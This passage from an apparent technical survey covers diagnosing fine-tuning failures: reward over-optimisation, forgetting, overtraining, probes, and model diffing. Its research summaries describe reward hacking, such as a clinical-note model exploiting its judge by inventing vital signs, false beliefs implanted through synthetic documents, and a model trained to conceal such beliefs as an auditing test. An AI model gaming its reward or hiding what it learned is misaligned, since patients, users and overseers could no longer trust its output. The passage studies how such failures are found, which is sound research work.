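Predicting the peak from early checkpoints is risky, particularly for reinforcement learning. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at a KL of 20 nats. If the true β is 0.36, 10% lower, the peak is at 35 nats. The reinforcement learning formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds for very small changes. The best-of-n formula has been more reliable. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000,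 or about 10 nats.

A widening gap between reward and goal does not by itself mean that the target is wrong. Suppose the reward is a response's true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Choosing high-reward responses then selects partly for quality and partly for noise. If the two have equal variance, each extra point of reward brings half a point of quality on average, so the gap keeps growing while quality keeps rising.

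An actual fall needs another explanation. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to responses moving outside the range on which the reward model was trained. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the same explanation. Early in training, high reward usually goes with real quality, but strong optimisation leads to unusual responses that the reward model scores inaccurately.

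Gao and colleagues found that the goal score at any given KL was the same with or without a stronger KL penalty. The penalty therefore worked like stopping early, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Larger reward models did help, because the gain in goal score faded more slowly.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve performance on the goal and to damage it, so developers cannot use the KL at one method's peak as a limit for another.

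### What later studies add

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the goal. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. Correcting for length during training did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

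Performance on the intended goal can occasionally recover after falling. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for best-of-n and similar sampling methods, the true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation increases, so it can rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The proof does not cover ordinary training runs, where I expect less regular curves.

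How far a developer can usefully go also depends on how much preference data they have. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the gain cannot exceed

σ √( 2 min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ),

where σ is the spread in quality among responses and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, moving further cannot raise this ceiling. With p = 1, that point is at 8.7 nats for 3,000 comparisons and 13.3 nats for 300,000. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the ceiling by only about 24%.

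Aouad and colleagues tested the relation with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and much smaller reward models trained on its labels. The relation explained 97% to 99% of the variation. However, they optimised with best-of-n and by directly reweighting the base model's responses. Reinforcement learning uses KL less efficiently than these methods, so the general pattern is more likely to carry over to a training run than the exact number of nats.

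### Choosing the independent score

A recent experiment shows how easily the reward can hide a wrong target. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train Qwen3-4B to write clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. A language model judged how complete each note was, and it tended to overrate notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure nobody had mentioned.

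Before training, the researchers had another model revise the judge's instructions using eight notes with reference scores. In one version these were typical notes from the base model. In the other they came from a model optimised against the original judge, with extra weight on its rarer notes. After 128 updates, the results were:

| Model | Reference quality | Notes with three or more invented vital signs |
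|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.651 | 1.6% |
| Judge revised on typical notes | 0.563 | 19.8% |
| Judge revised on optimised notes | 0.658 | 1.0% |

The original judge's completeness score rose in both runs, so it could not be used to tell the harmful run from the harmless one. The reference scores came from a stronger language model rather than physicians, but a blood pressure that appears nowhere in the conversation is an error by any standard.

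Invented vital signs were rare in the base model's notes, so a developer who checked the judge only on those notes would probably have missed the flaw. The independent score should therefore also cover responses from late checkpoints, which are more likely to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

### What further training costs

Moving further from the base model can also damage skills that the developer wanted to keep. Shenfeld and colleagues could predict this forgetting well from KL(base‖fine-tuned) on the new task, both in their digit network and in their language models. *Retaining by Doing* found a much weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52, which explains only about 27% of the variation. However, Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve, which can explain more of the variation than a straight line.

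The digit experiment has the stronger design. It produced about 500 models and checkpoints per method, across many learning rates. Two arbitrary ways of labelling the SFT data led to the same relation between KL and forgetting. SFT on labels constructed to solve the task with the smallest possible KL caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that KL matters, not just the choice of method. But it comes from a tiny network, and the language-model results come from a single 3-billion-parameter model trained on three tasks.

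*Retaining by Doing* covers more realistic variety with far fewer runs. Its correlation pools 18 runs from two models, three methods and three tasks, and the tasks have very different KL scales. One model trained on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, reached a KL of 71 without forgetting anything. Another, trained on MMLU, lost 14 points on other tasks at a KL of only 3.

Within each task, the correlation between KL and forgetting is about 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown. These figures are rough because each task has only six runs, and they mostly reflect the reinforcement learning runs, which had both low KL and little forgetting. Between the two kinds of SFT, one on the model's own correct answers and one on a larger model's answers, the run with the higher KL forgot more in only two of six comparisons.

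KL therefore seems useful for comparing very different runs on the same task, but poor at ranking similar ones. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that higher KL went with more forgetting on one dataset, but on another, KL's correlation with lost instruction-following was often negative. It too had only six runs for each combination of model and task.

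*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) offers a reason for the mixed results. It proves that KL measured on an old task limits how much performance on that task can fall. KL measured on the new task limits that drop only if the two tasks involve similar text. A developer who knows which skills must survive should therefore test those skills directly and also measure KL on prompts that use them.

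Changing the training data can reduce the forgetting that longer SFT causes. In a simplified model with one old and one new behaviour, *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that SFT on new examples alone eventually drives the old behaviour's share to zero. If a fraction λ of the training examples show the old behaviour, it keeps a share of λ. *Retaining by Doing* found a method that needs no old examples. When the current model generated fresh training responses at the start of each pass, SFT reached its usual accuracy with little or no forgetting.

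### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

Sometimes the fine-tuning recipe is sound, but longer pretraining has made the base model easier to damage. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) call this catastrophic overtraining in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They took checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B and fine-tuned them to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, it was over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks, at about the level of a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

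To find out why, Springer and colleagues added random noise to the weights of small models. The longer a model had been pretrained, the more damage the same amount of noise did, and the same was true of fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. At first, pretraining improves a model faster than it makes the model fragile, but eventually the added fragility outweighs the improvement.

A weakness of the OLMo-1B comparison is that the learning rate fell during pretraining and so differed between checkpoints. The researchers removed this difference by pretraining models of 15 to 90 million parameters separately for each training length, and the effect remained. They did not find the effect in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens, so it is unclear how much it matters for large models.

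Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace the effect to sharpness, which measures how strongly the loss curves in its most sensitive direction. Lowering the learning rate during pretraining increases sharpness. In the earlier formula for the gain, gt − ½ht², a sharper model has a larger h for the skills it already has. If h doubles and g stays the same, the best update is half as large, so a recipe that suited an earlier base model can overshoot on a sharper one.

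More training is then the wrong remedy, even if the fine-tuned model looks weak. A lower learning rate may help. In four models with about 1 billion parameters, Rofin and colleagues found that lower rates preserved more general ability at the same SFT loss. In *Retaining by Doing*, however, a lower rate reduced forgetting but did not reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more passes over the data. Developers who control pretraining can also change it to make the model less sensitive to later updates, as in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*.

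To check for overtraining, a developer can apply the same fine-tuning recipe to an earlier pretraining checkpoint. If the earlier checkpoint starts out worse but ends up better, the problem is probably the base model's sensitivity rather than the fine-tuning data.

### Learned and lost

A behaviour can also be missing from the final model because a later stage weakened it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested whether an intervention before post-training survives what follows. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses selected documents. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, and made three versions:

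- One trained on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which fictional AI systems behave well.
- One trained on the same number of documents in which they behave badly.
- One control version that skipped this stage.

All three then went through SFT and RLVR on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions, with no safety training. Their general abilities ended up about the same. The effect of the documents depended on how closely the test resembled them:

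| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios | Good-behaviour version best, control next, bad-behaviour version worst |
| Conversations | The two midtrained versions mostly similar, and equal to or better than the control |
| Tasks in which the model acts as an agent | No significant difference on average |

The effect therefore persisted on tests close to the training documents, though it was smaller than in the earlier study that supplied them, and it did not carry over to more realistic tests. Without the bad-behaviour version, the researchers could have credited the good examples for any improvement over the control in the conversations. The bad examples mostly had a similar effect, which suggests that midtraining may simply have made AI alignment more prominent to the model.

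It is less clear whether the broader effect disappeared or never existed. OpenAI tracked the scores through reinforcement learning, but by then the models had been through midtraining and SFT. Telling the two explanations apart would require testing the models immediately before and after each stage. The researchers note that 340 million tokens may have been too few, in which case the problem would partly be too little change.

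Checkpoints alone can mislead, because later stages may change the behaviour for other reasons. A control run that skips only the intervention solves this. Suppose the scores on some test are:

| | Before the intervention | After it | After later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the intervention | 60 | 80 | 85 |
| Control run | 60 | 60 | 85 |

The score with the intervention never falls, but the intervention's effect shrinks from 20 points to zero because later training raises the control to the same score. If the first row were 60, 61 and 85 instead, the model would never have learned much from the intervention. If it were 60, 80 and 62 while the control stayed at 60, later training would have removed most of what the model had learned.

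If the model never learned the behaviour, the developer has to change the intervention, perhaps by using more or different data. If the model learned it but later lost it, the developer can move the intervention to a later stage of training or mix some of its data into the training that follows.

A lost behaviour may still be easy to recover. *Retaining by Doing* cites earlier studies in which a little retraining, or a carefully chosen prompt, brought back abilities that a model seemed to have forgotten. A developer can test for this by briefly retraining the final model and the control on the same few examples. If the final model recovers the behaviour much faster than the control learns it, later training suppressed the behaviour without erasing it.

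## Did the internal representations change?

Brief retraining can reveal an ability that a model has kept but no longer shows. Researchers can look more directly for the information behind such an ability with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from the model's activations. Probing before and after fine-tuning can show whether that information is still there and whether the model still encodes it in the same way.

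### Training and testing a probe

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The procedure is typical:

1. Collect labelled texts. Tsatsos used XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones with similar alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process.
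2. Run the model on each text and record its activations at one layer. Tsatsos averaged them over the last eight tokens of the prompt, which gives a vector x of 4,096 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B.
3. Train a linear classifier, which finds weights w and an offset b that make w·x + b positive for unsafe prompts and negative for safe ones.
4. Test the classifier on texts that it did not see during training.

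The last step is essential because a probe has so many weights. With 450 prompts and 4,096 numbers per prompt, a linear classifier can almost always separate its training prompts perfectly, even with random labels. The test texts should also differ in wording from the training texts. Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups by the kind of alarming wording and always tested the probe on a group it had not been trained on.

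The usual score for a probe is the AUC, the probability that it ranks a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Tsatsos tested four base models and found AUCs from 0.88 to 0.93.

A simpler alternative is to subtract the average activation for safe prompts from the average for unsafe ones, which gives a direction in activation space. Researchers can compare these directions between models, or add one to a model's activations and see how its behaviour changes.

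### Reusing the old probe or training a new one

Applying the base model's probe unchanged to the fine-tuned model tests whether the information still lies along roughly the same direction. To test whether the information is still there in any linear form, a researcher can train a new probe on the fine-tuned model's activations.

Suppose the activations for the two classes form round clouds of equal spread, and let d′ be the distance between their centres divided by that spread. The best linear probe then has

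AUC = Φ( d′/√2 ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If fine-tuning rotates the direction between the centres by an angle θ, the old probe keeps a separation of d′ cos θ. With d′ = 2:

| Rotation | Separation for the old probe | AUC of the old probe | AUC of a new probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 30° | 1.73 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 60° | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
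| 90° | 0 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

An old probe can therefore keep working after a considerable rotation. Tsatsos applied each base model's probe to two of its descendants, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained by SFT on text from DeepSeek-R1. The direction between safe and unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. In the reasoning models, the old probe kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than the 82% to 86% expected from the angles. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the probe's output.

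The rotation was not specific to safety either. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and in the reasoning models these rotated by comparable amounts. Without the controls, it would have been easy to mistake a general effect of training for a change in how the model represents harm.

### Combining probe results with behaviour

If a probe worked on the base model, the results after fine-tuning suggest the following:

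| Old probe | New probe | Intended behaviour | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Present | Training changed how the model uses information it already had |
| Works | Works | Absent | The information is there, but the answers do not use it as intended |
| Fails | Works | Present | The representation changed form, and the behaviour was learned |
| Fails | Works | Absent | The model changed substantially, so wrong change is likely |
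| Fails | Fails | Absent | Training may have damaged the information |
| Fails | Fails | Present | The behaviour relies on something else, or the probe looked in the wrong place |

If no probe worked on the base model, the model may never have had the information. If a new probe also fails on the fine-tuned model, that suggests training has not yet added it.

The second row is the hardest to interpret. Training may have been too weak to connect the information to the answer, or it may have connected the answer to something else.

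### Old abilities under new behaviour

Early studies found that fine-tuning often leaves existing abilities in place. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues studied small models whose abilities they could control. In one experiment, they took a model that could count one letter in a string and fine-tuned it to count another. Fine-tuning mostly added a thin "wrapper" on top of the existing ability. A linear probe could still recover the pretrained model's outputs, and a few steps of retraining made the model use the old ability again.

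The same study shows how a wrapper can be the wrong change. Suppose a model that can already count *a*'s is trained to count *b*'s, and every training string contains exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model can get every training example right by counting the *a*'s and adding one. If it does, it will answer six for a string with five *a*'s and two *b*'s. A probe for the number of *a*'s would work perfectly before and after training, so it could not detect the shortcut.

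Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar pattern in a real language model, GPT2-medium. They trained a probe that recognised toxic comments with 94% accuracy and used it to find weight vectors that make toxic words more likely. They then trained the model with DPO to favour non-toxic text. On 1,199 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

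DPO hardly changed the toxic vectors, whose cosine similarity before and after training was above 0.99. But the model activated them less, because small changes across many layers had shifted the activations that normally trigger them. A researcher who looked only at those vectors could conclude that DPO had done nothing, although toxicity had more than halved. The probe is not an independent measure of what DPO changed, because Lee and colleagues also used it to generate the toxic training examples.

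### Knowledge, truth and refusal

In larger models, post-training changes some representations more than others. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) compares pretrained and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

To locate factual knowledge, the researchers gave a model a false statement, such as one placing Seattle in France. They then replaced its activations at one layer and position with those from a true statement about Paris, and measured how far its answer moved towards "TRUE". In the Llama models, the maps of influential locations before and after post-training correlated at about 0.98 or higher. Transferring activations from the pretrained model to the post-trained one nearly always worked, but transferring them the other way often failed. Post-training therefore kept the old representations usable and added new ones.

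The representation of truth also changed little. Du and colleagues trained a probe on pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and applied it to the chat model. On six sets of statements, its accuracy was within four percentage points of that of a probe trained on the chat model. Adding the pretrained model's truth direction to the chat model's activations flipped the chat model's answers about as well as adding the chat model's own truth direction.

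Refusal was different. Adding the chat model's own refusal direction to its activations made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the pretrained model's direction made it refuse only 8%. But in a separate SFT version of the same pretrained model, the pretrained direction caused refusals 85% of the time, so how well a refusal direction transfers depends on the post-training.

This need not conflict with the results from Tsatsos, who used the same pretrained model and chat model. The old probe for harmful requests scored 0.925 on the chat model in that study, close to the 0.948 of a new probe. But the two tests measure different things, since a direction can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones without being the direction that makes later layers produce a refusal. The prompts and token positions also differed between the studies.

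Du and colleagues also examined "entropy neurons", which make a model's predictions more or less certain without changing which token it ranks first. These neurons were largely the same before and after post-training, so the neurons could not explain why the models' confidence had changed. Other relevant parts of the models may still have changed.

Different training methods also produce different refusal directions. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three pretrained models to refuse harmful requests using SFT, SFT with written reasoning about safety, and ORPO, which learns from preference pairs as DPO does. Each method moved the refusal direction away from the pretrained model's and away from those of the other two methods. The directions from SFT and ORPO were the most similar to each other in all three models. The behaviour of the Llama-3.1-8B versions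 was:

| Version | Harmful attempts that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| SFT | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| SFT with reasoning | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| ORPO | 1.2% | 34.4% |

Among the trained versions, SFT and ORPO had the most similar refusal directions, but their success rates differed the most. The SFT model's refusal direction had clearly moved, yet the model refused most of the harmless prompts and still complied with about a third of the harmful attempts. A new refusal direction therefore makes "too little change" a less likely explanation, but it is not evidence that training succeeded.

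Nguyen and colleagues attribute the different directions to the training method and not just the data, but the data differed too. ORPO needs preference pairs, so they trained the ORPO version on 11,179 prompts instead of the 20,000 examples used for SFT. The reasoning version learned from additional text.

### How firmly a model has learned a fact

Probes can also help test whether a model has absorbed new facts or merely repeats them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on synthetic documents that treated a false claim as true, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then applied a probe trained on ordinary true and false statements. Except for the most absurd claims, the probe mostly classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false.

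But a system prompt stating the false claim had much the same effect on the probe. The prompted models often abandoned the claim when another model argued against it, while the fine-tuned ones usually defended it. An ordinary truth probe can therefore give the same result for a durable change and a temporary one.

Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, and the test also included 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 topics, then tested it on the remaining one. Because some of the implanted facts were true, the probe could not succeed merely by recognising what the model had learned from synthetic documents.

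The probe identified most of the implanted false claims as false. It missed all the claims about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about slightly earlier events. The model represented only these plausible claims like genuine knowledge.

The model may still treat a claim as true even if the probe identifies it. The researchers found that the probe relied partly on features related to hypothetical scenarios and to how ordinary a text seemed. The synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, so the probe may have detected their style. Detection alone is therefore weak evidence that the model needs more training on the fact.

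Training on false documents can also affect unrelated knowledge. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, trained a truth probe on post-trained Qwen3-14B and kept it fixed while they fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents. The probe's AUC for distinguishing real things from fictional ones fell from 0.84 to 0.65. When they instead fine-tuned the pretrained model and added the resulting weight update to the post-trained one, the AUC fell only to 0.75.

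The score on the old probe fell, which could just mean that the direction had rotated, but the model's answers changed too. The probability it gave to the fictional Tyrell Corporation being real rose from 3% to 53% with direct fine-tuning and to 18% with the transferred update. This supports a diagnosis of wrong change, even though the model had learned the intended claims.

In Llama-3.3-70B, by contrast, the old probe's AUC fell only from 0.84 to 0.82. But the model's average probability of being real was 78 percentage points higher for real things than for made-up ones before the change, and only 23 points higher after it. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay high even when the gap between two classes shrinks a lot. Researchers should report the average scores as well.

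### Information that the answers do not use

A model's answers can be poor even when its activations contain the right information. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six pretrained models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Laubrock used d′ to score both the answers and probes of the activations. For the answers, Laubrock calculated d′ from the difference between the log-probabilities of the words for "AI" and "human", which reveals a preference even if the model always gives the same answer. A d′ of zero is chance, and a negative d′ means the model tends to rank the texts the wrong way round.

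Probes separated the texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for short chat messages and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The models' answers were mostly near chance or worse, and post-training lowered their d′ by 0.34 on average.

For negated statements, such as a sentence that a city is *not* in China, post-training had the opposite effect. SFT raised the answer score of the pretrained OLMo 2 model from 0.80 to 3.36, and that of the pretrained Apertus model from −0.88 to 4.54, the highest possible value. Probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly both before and after SFT, so their accuracy did not reflect the improvement.

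The measured change also depends on which tokens are probed. In the authorship task, Laubrock found that old probes lost little at the tokens of the text, at most 0.15 in d′ on average. At the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, they lost 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the layers.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) examines models that refuse at the start of a response but not later. Probes could still detect harmfulness deep into a response, even when the output no longer showed any refusal. They were over 99.5% accurate when applied to re-inserted copies of the tokens that open the assistant's turn, but consistently less accurate at the last token the model had written.

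### Controls and causal checks

A good probe score shows that a classifier can find some information in the model's representations, but the model may not use that information. Several controls help interpret the score.

**Random labels.** If a probe also scores well on held-out texts when the labels are shuffled, the test is flawed. Laubrock's probes fell to an AUC of 0.50 with shuffled labels, as they should.

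A classifier can sometimes predict the label from a text's wording alone. On XSTest, the best text-only classifier had an AUC of 0.73, well below the probes. On a second set of prompts, the text classifier scored 0.64 and the probes scored between 0.67 and 0.84. Tsatsos also found that the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so they were partly detecting alarming language. In the authorship task, a classifier based on word frequencies had a d′ of 1.73 on chat messages, higher than the typical probe.

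A probe may rely on clues that work for only one type of text. When Laubrock applied probes trained on newspaper articles to chat messages, the probes tended to rank the human messages as more AI-like than the AI ones.

A researcher can test whether a model uses the information by adding the probe's direction to the model's activations, or removing it, and observing the behaviour. The behaviour should change as predicted, and more than it does with random directions of the same size, while unrelated abilities should stay about the same. For example, when Lee and colleagues subtracted the toxicity direction from the original GPT2-medium, the toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.245. The model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, about as much as it did after DPO.

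Laubrock applied this check to negated statements. Moving the activations along the truth direction shifted the answers more than moving them along control directions in the SFT versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, but had no clear effect in the pretrained versions. This is consistent with SFT having connected the answer to information that was already there. But Laubrock treats the result only as a consistency check, because at the last token the direction may largely represent the answer the model is about to give.

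Swapping activations between the two models provides stronger evidence. At layer 12 of 32, Laubrock replaced only the pretrained OLMo 2 model's activations for the negated statement with the SFT model's. This transferred 82% of the improvement. SFT had therefore changed how the model represents the statement itself, which the perfect probe scores could not show.

### When a probe supports "too little change"

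Laubrock's most useful experiment for diagnosis compared several ways of training the pretrained OLMo 2 7B. Every run used the same 20,000 conversations, and some added about 2,000 news articles with the question of whether a person or an AI had written them. The labels were correct, random, or based on the stereotype that formal writing comes from AI. The table shows the drop in an old probe's d′ at the last token for newspaper texts, and the d′ of the model's answers.

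| Added labels | Loss for the old probe | Answers on newspaper texts | Answers on chat messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | −0.06 | 0.04 |
| Random | 0.86 | −0.06 | −0.21 |
| Stereotyped | 0.77 | −0.35 | −0.29 |
| Correct | 2.09 | 2.18 | −0.58 |

Answers on newspaper texts were equally poor in the run without added labels and the run with random labels, but the old probe distinguishes the two. Without added labels, the activations at the last token were hardly reorganised, which suggests too little change. With random labels, they changed much more, but the model learned nothing useful about authorship. Some of that change may only reflect the model learning to reply with one of the two answer words, which it did not fully learn to do without added labels.

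The correct labels show that the pretrained model already had usable information and that fairly little training could connect that information to the answer. But the same training made the answers on chat messages worse than chance. A new probe separated those messages almost as well after training (d′ = 1.32) as before (d′ = 1.42), so the information was not lost.

To find the cause, Laubrock trained a probe on the pretrained model to recognise AI-written news and applied it to the chat messages. The probe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of models trained on correct labels, compared with 0.04 for models trained on random labels. The models trained on correct labels had apparently learned to recognise AI-written news and used the same clues on chat messages, where they were misleading. More training on news would probably not fix this, but training on examples from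 chats might.

A diagnosis of too little change is most convincing when the model's preferences between possible answers have barely changed, a new probe finds the necessary information, and the old probe still works at the position where the model forms its answer. The old probe's score should also be below its maximum, so that a change would be visible. More training on good examples is then a reasonable next step.

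An old probe that still works is much less informative after reinforcement learning. Tsatsos left out reinforcement-learning models because their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, so almost any probe would have transferred. Yet *Sparse but Critical* showed, by swapping tokens, that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model by changing a small share of its token choices, so even an old probe that works perfectly cannot show whether such a run changed the model enough.

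A failed probe can mislead too, because the information may be in another layer or in a form that a linear classifier cannot detect. Before concluding that training has not added a fact, a researcher should check that the same kind of probe can find similar facts that the model reliably uses.

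## What did the model learn instead?

A probe can only find a property that a researcher thought to look for. When a fine-tune goes wrong, the developer often doesn't know what the model learned instead, and the repair depends on it. For instance, a model that learned to copy stock phrases needs more varied examples. Several methods search for the unintended lesson by comparing the original and fine-tuned models without first guessing what changed, an approach called model diffing.

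### Comparing sampled answers

The simplest method gives both models the same prompts and asks another language model how the answers differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, did this with 1,000 real user prompts:

1. For each prompt, a language model lists the differences between the two answers.
2. A clustering program groups similar differences.
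3. A language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "the fine-tuned model gives more dangerous advice".
4. The majority of the differences in the group determine which model the hypothesis is about.

The other method in the comparison uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A separate "reader" model processes both sets of answers, and the features whose frequency differs most between the two become the hypotheses.

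To test the hypotheses, a judge model examined pairs of answers to 500 new prompts. It measured how often the described behaviour appeared and, when it did, how often it was in the model the hypothesis predicted. These two figures need to be reported separately because different combinations of them can produce the same difference in frequency between the models. A behaviour that appears in 10% of answer pairs, always in the predicted model, produces a 10-point difference. So does one that appears in every pair but in the predicted model only 55% of the time.

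The two methods did about equally well on both measures in three comparisons. After Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to give risky financial advice, both methods detected the harmful advice, although it appeared in only 3.4% of the answer pairs. Only the simple method detected the drop in average answer length from 496 tokens to 68. Both methods also found that a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version.

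In the third comparison, both methods missed the main change. Other researchers had fine-tuned Gemma-2-9b-it to assume that the user is a woman, but the sampled answers never stated this assumption. The methods instead detected shorter and poorer answers, which were real side effects. As with token-level divergence, a change can go unnoticed if none of the prompts bring it out.

Three comparisons are too few to rank the methods, but the simple method doesn't require access to the weights and is a sensible first step.

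Sparse features can also come from the two models' own activations. A crosscoder learns one dictionary of features for both models, and features that only one model uses are candidates for what training added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an alternative that adapts a dictionary in stages to separate changes caused by new text from changes in the model.

The dictionary itself can create apparent differences. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a toy model with known factors, where a gap between shared and exclusive features appeared when the dictionary had 1,024 features for 700 factors and disappeared when it had 4,096 features for 450 factors.

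### Activation differences on unrelated text

A narrow fine-tune can leave a trace even on text that has nothing to do with it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models over 10,000 samples of web text before and after narrow fine-tuning. The base models here were already post-trained chat models. At each of the first five tokens, the researchers computed

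δ = average of (fine-tuned activation − base activation)

in the middle layer. They then read δ in two ways. They inserted it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, to see which tokens came out, and they added a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model wrote.

One model had learned a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. When the researchers added δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about a "cozy cat coffee".

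To measure how informative these readings are, Minder and colleagues gave them to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning. Another model graded the description from 1 to 5. Across 33 fine-tunes of seven models, the results were:

| What the agent could use | Broad purpose identified (grade 2 or more) | Details identified (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of δ only | 82% | 24% |
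| Readings of δ and 5 prompts to both models | 91% | 30% |
| 50 prompts to both models, no readings | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a constant push towards cake lowers the loss on all of them. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the base model's. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

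Adding unrelated text to the training data mostly removed the trace. With equal amounts of unrelated text and original training data, no agent averaged above grade 2. However, the models, especially Llama 3.2 1B, also learned the intended false facts less well, which may be why part of the trace disappeared.

### Tokens that training made more likely

In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) use logits instead to find what the model learned. Their recommended settings use the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 web documents. At each of these 30,000 positions, the method subtracts the base model's logits from the fine-tuned model's and lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. It then counts how many lists each token appears in.

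At any one position, this ranking is the same as ranking tokens by the change in their log-probability, because the two measures differ by a constant. Tokens that remain extremely unlikely can therefore rank high. If training raises a token's probability from one in ten million to one in 100,000, the token will almost never appear in sampled text, and the KL divergence rises by less than 0.0001 nats. But the token's log-probability rises by 4.6, which may well put it on the list.

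This sensitivity helps when the training data is mixed. Kocher and colleagues tested versions of Qwen3-1.7B that had learned false facts about baking from documents mixed with up to twice as much unrelated text. At every ratio, the token lists were more relevant than those from activation differences and helped an agent write better descriptions.

They also tried a harder case, a version of Llama 3.3 70B that Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had released to test auditing methods. This model had learned 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer and was then trained to conceal them. The top tokens, which included "Kotlin", "chocolate" and "decimal", related to at least a third of the beliefs.

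Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens to a known list of beliefs, which a developer with a failed fine-tune would not have. The token "chocolate" suggests what to ask the model about, but it does not alone reveal the belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even when it is inappropriate.

The choice of text also matters. Multilingual text brought up colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish. Mathematics problems brought up "odds", which matched a belief about how to write probabilities.

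A single list of tokens can mix several things the model learned, so Kocher and colleagues also used non-negative matrix factorisation, which groups tokens that tend to rise in the same contexts. For a model trained on false facts about both baking and Python comments, one group was mostly about baking and another about code. A third was almost entirely fragments of capitalised words from the headings of the synthetic documents. The researchers had not meant to teach the model these headings, and a developer could remove them from the data.

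### Training a model to describe its own change

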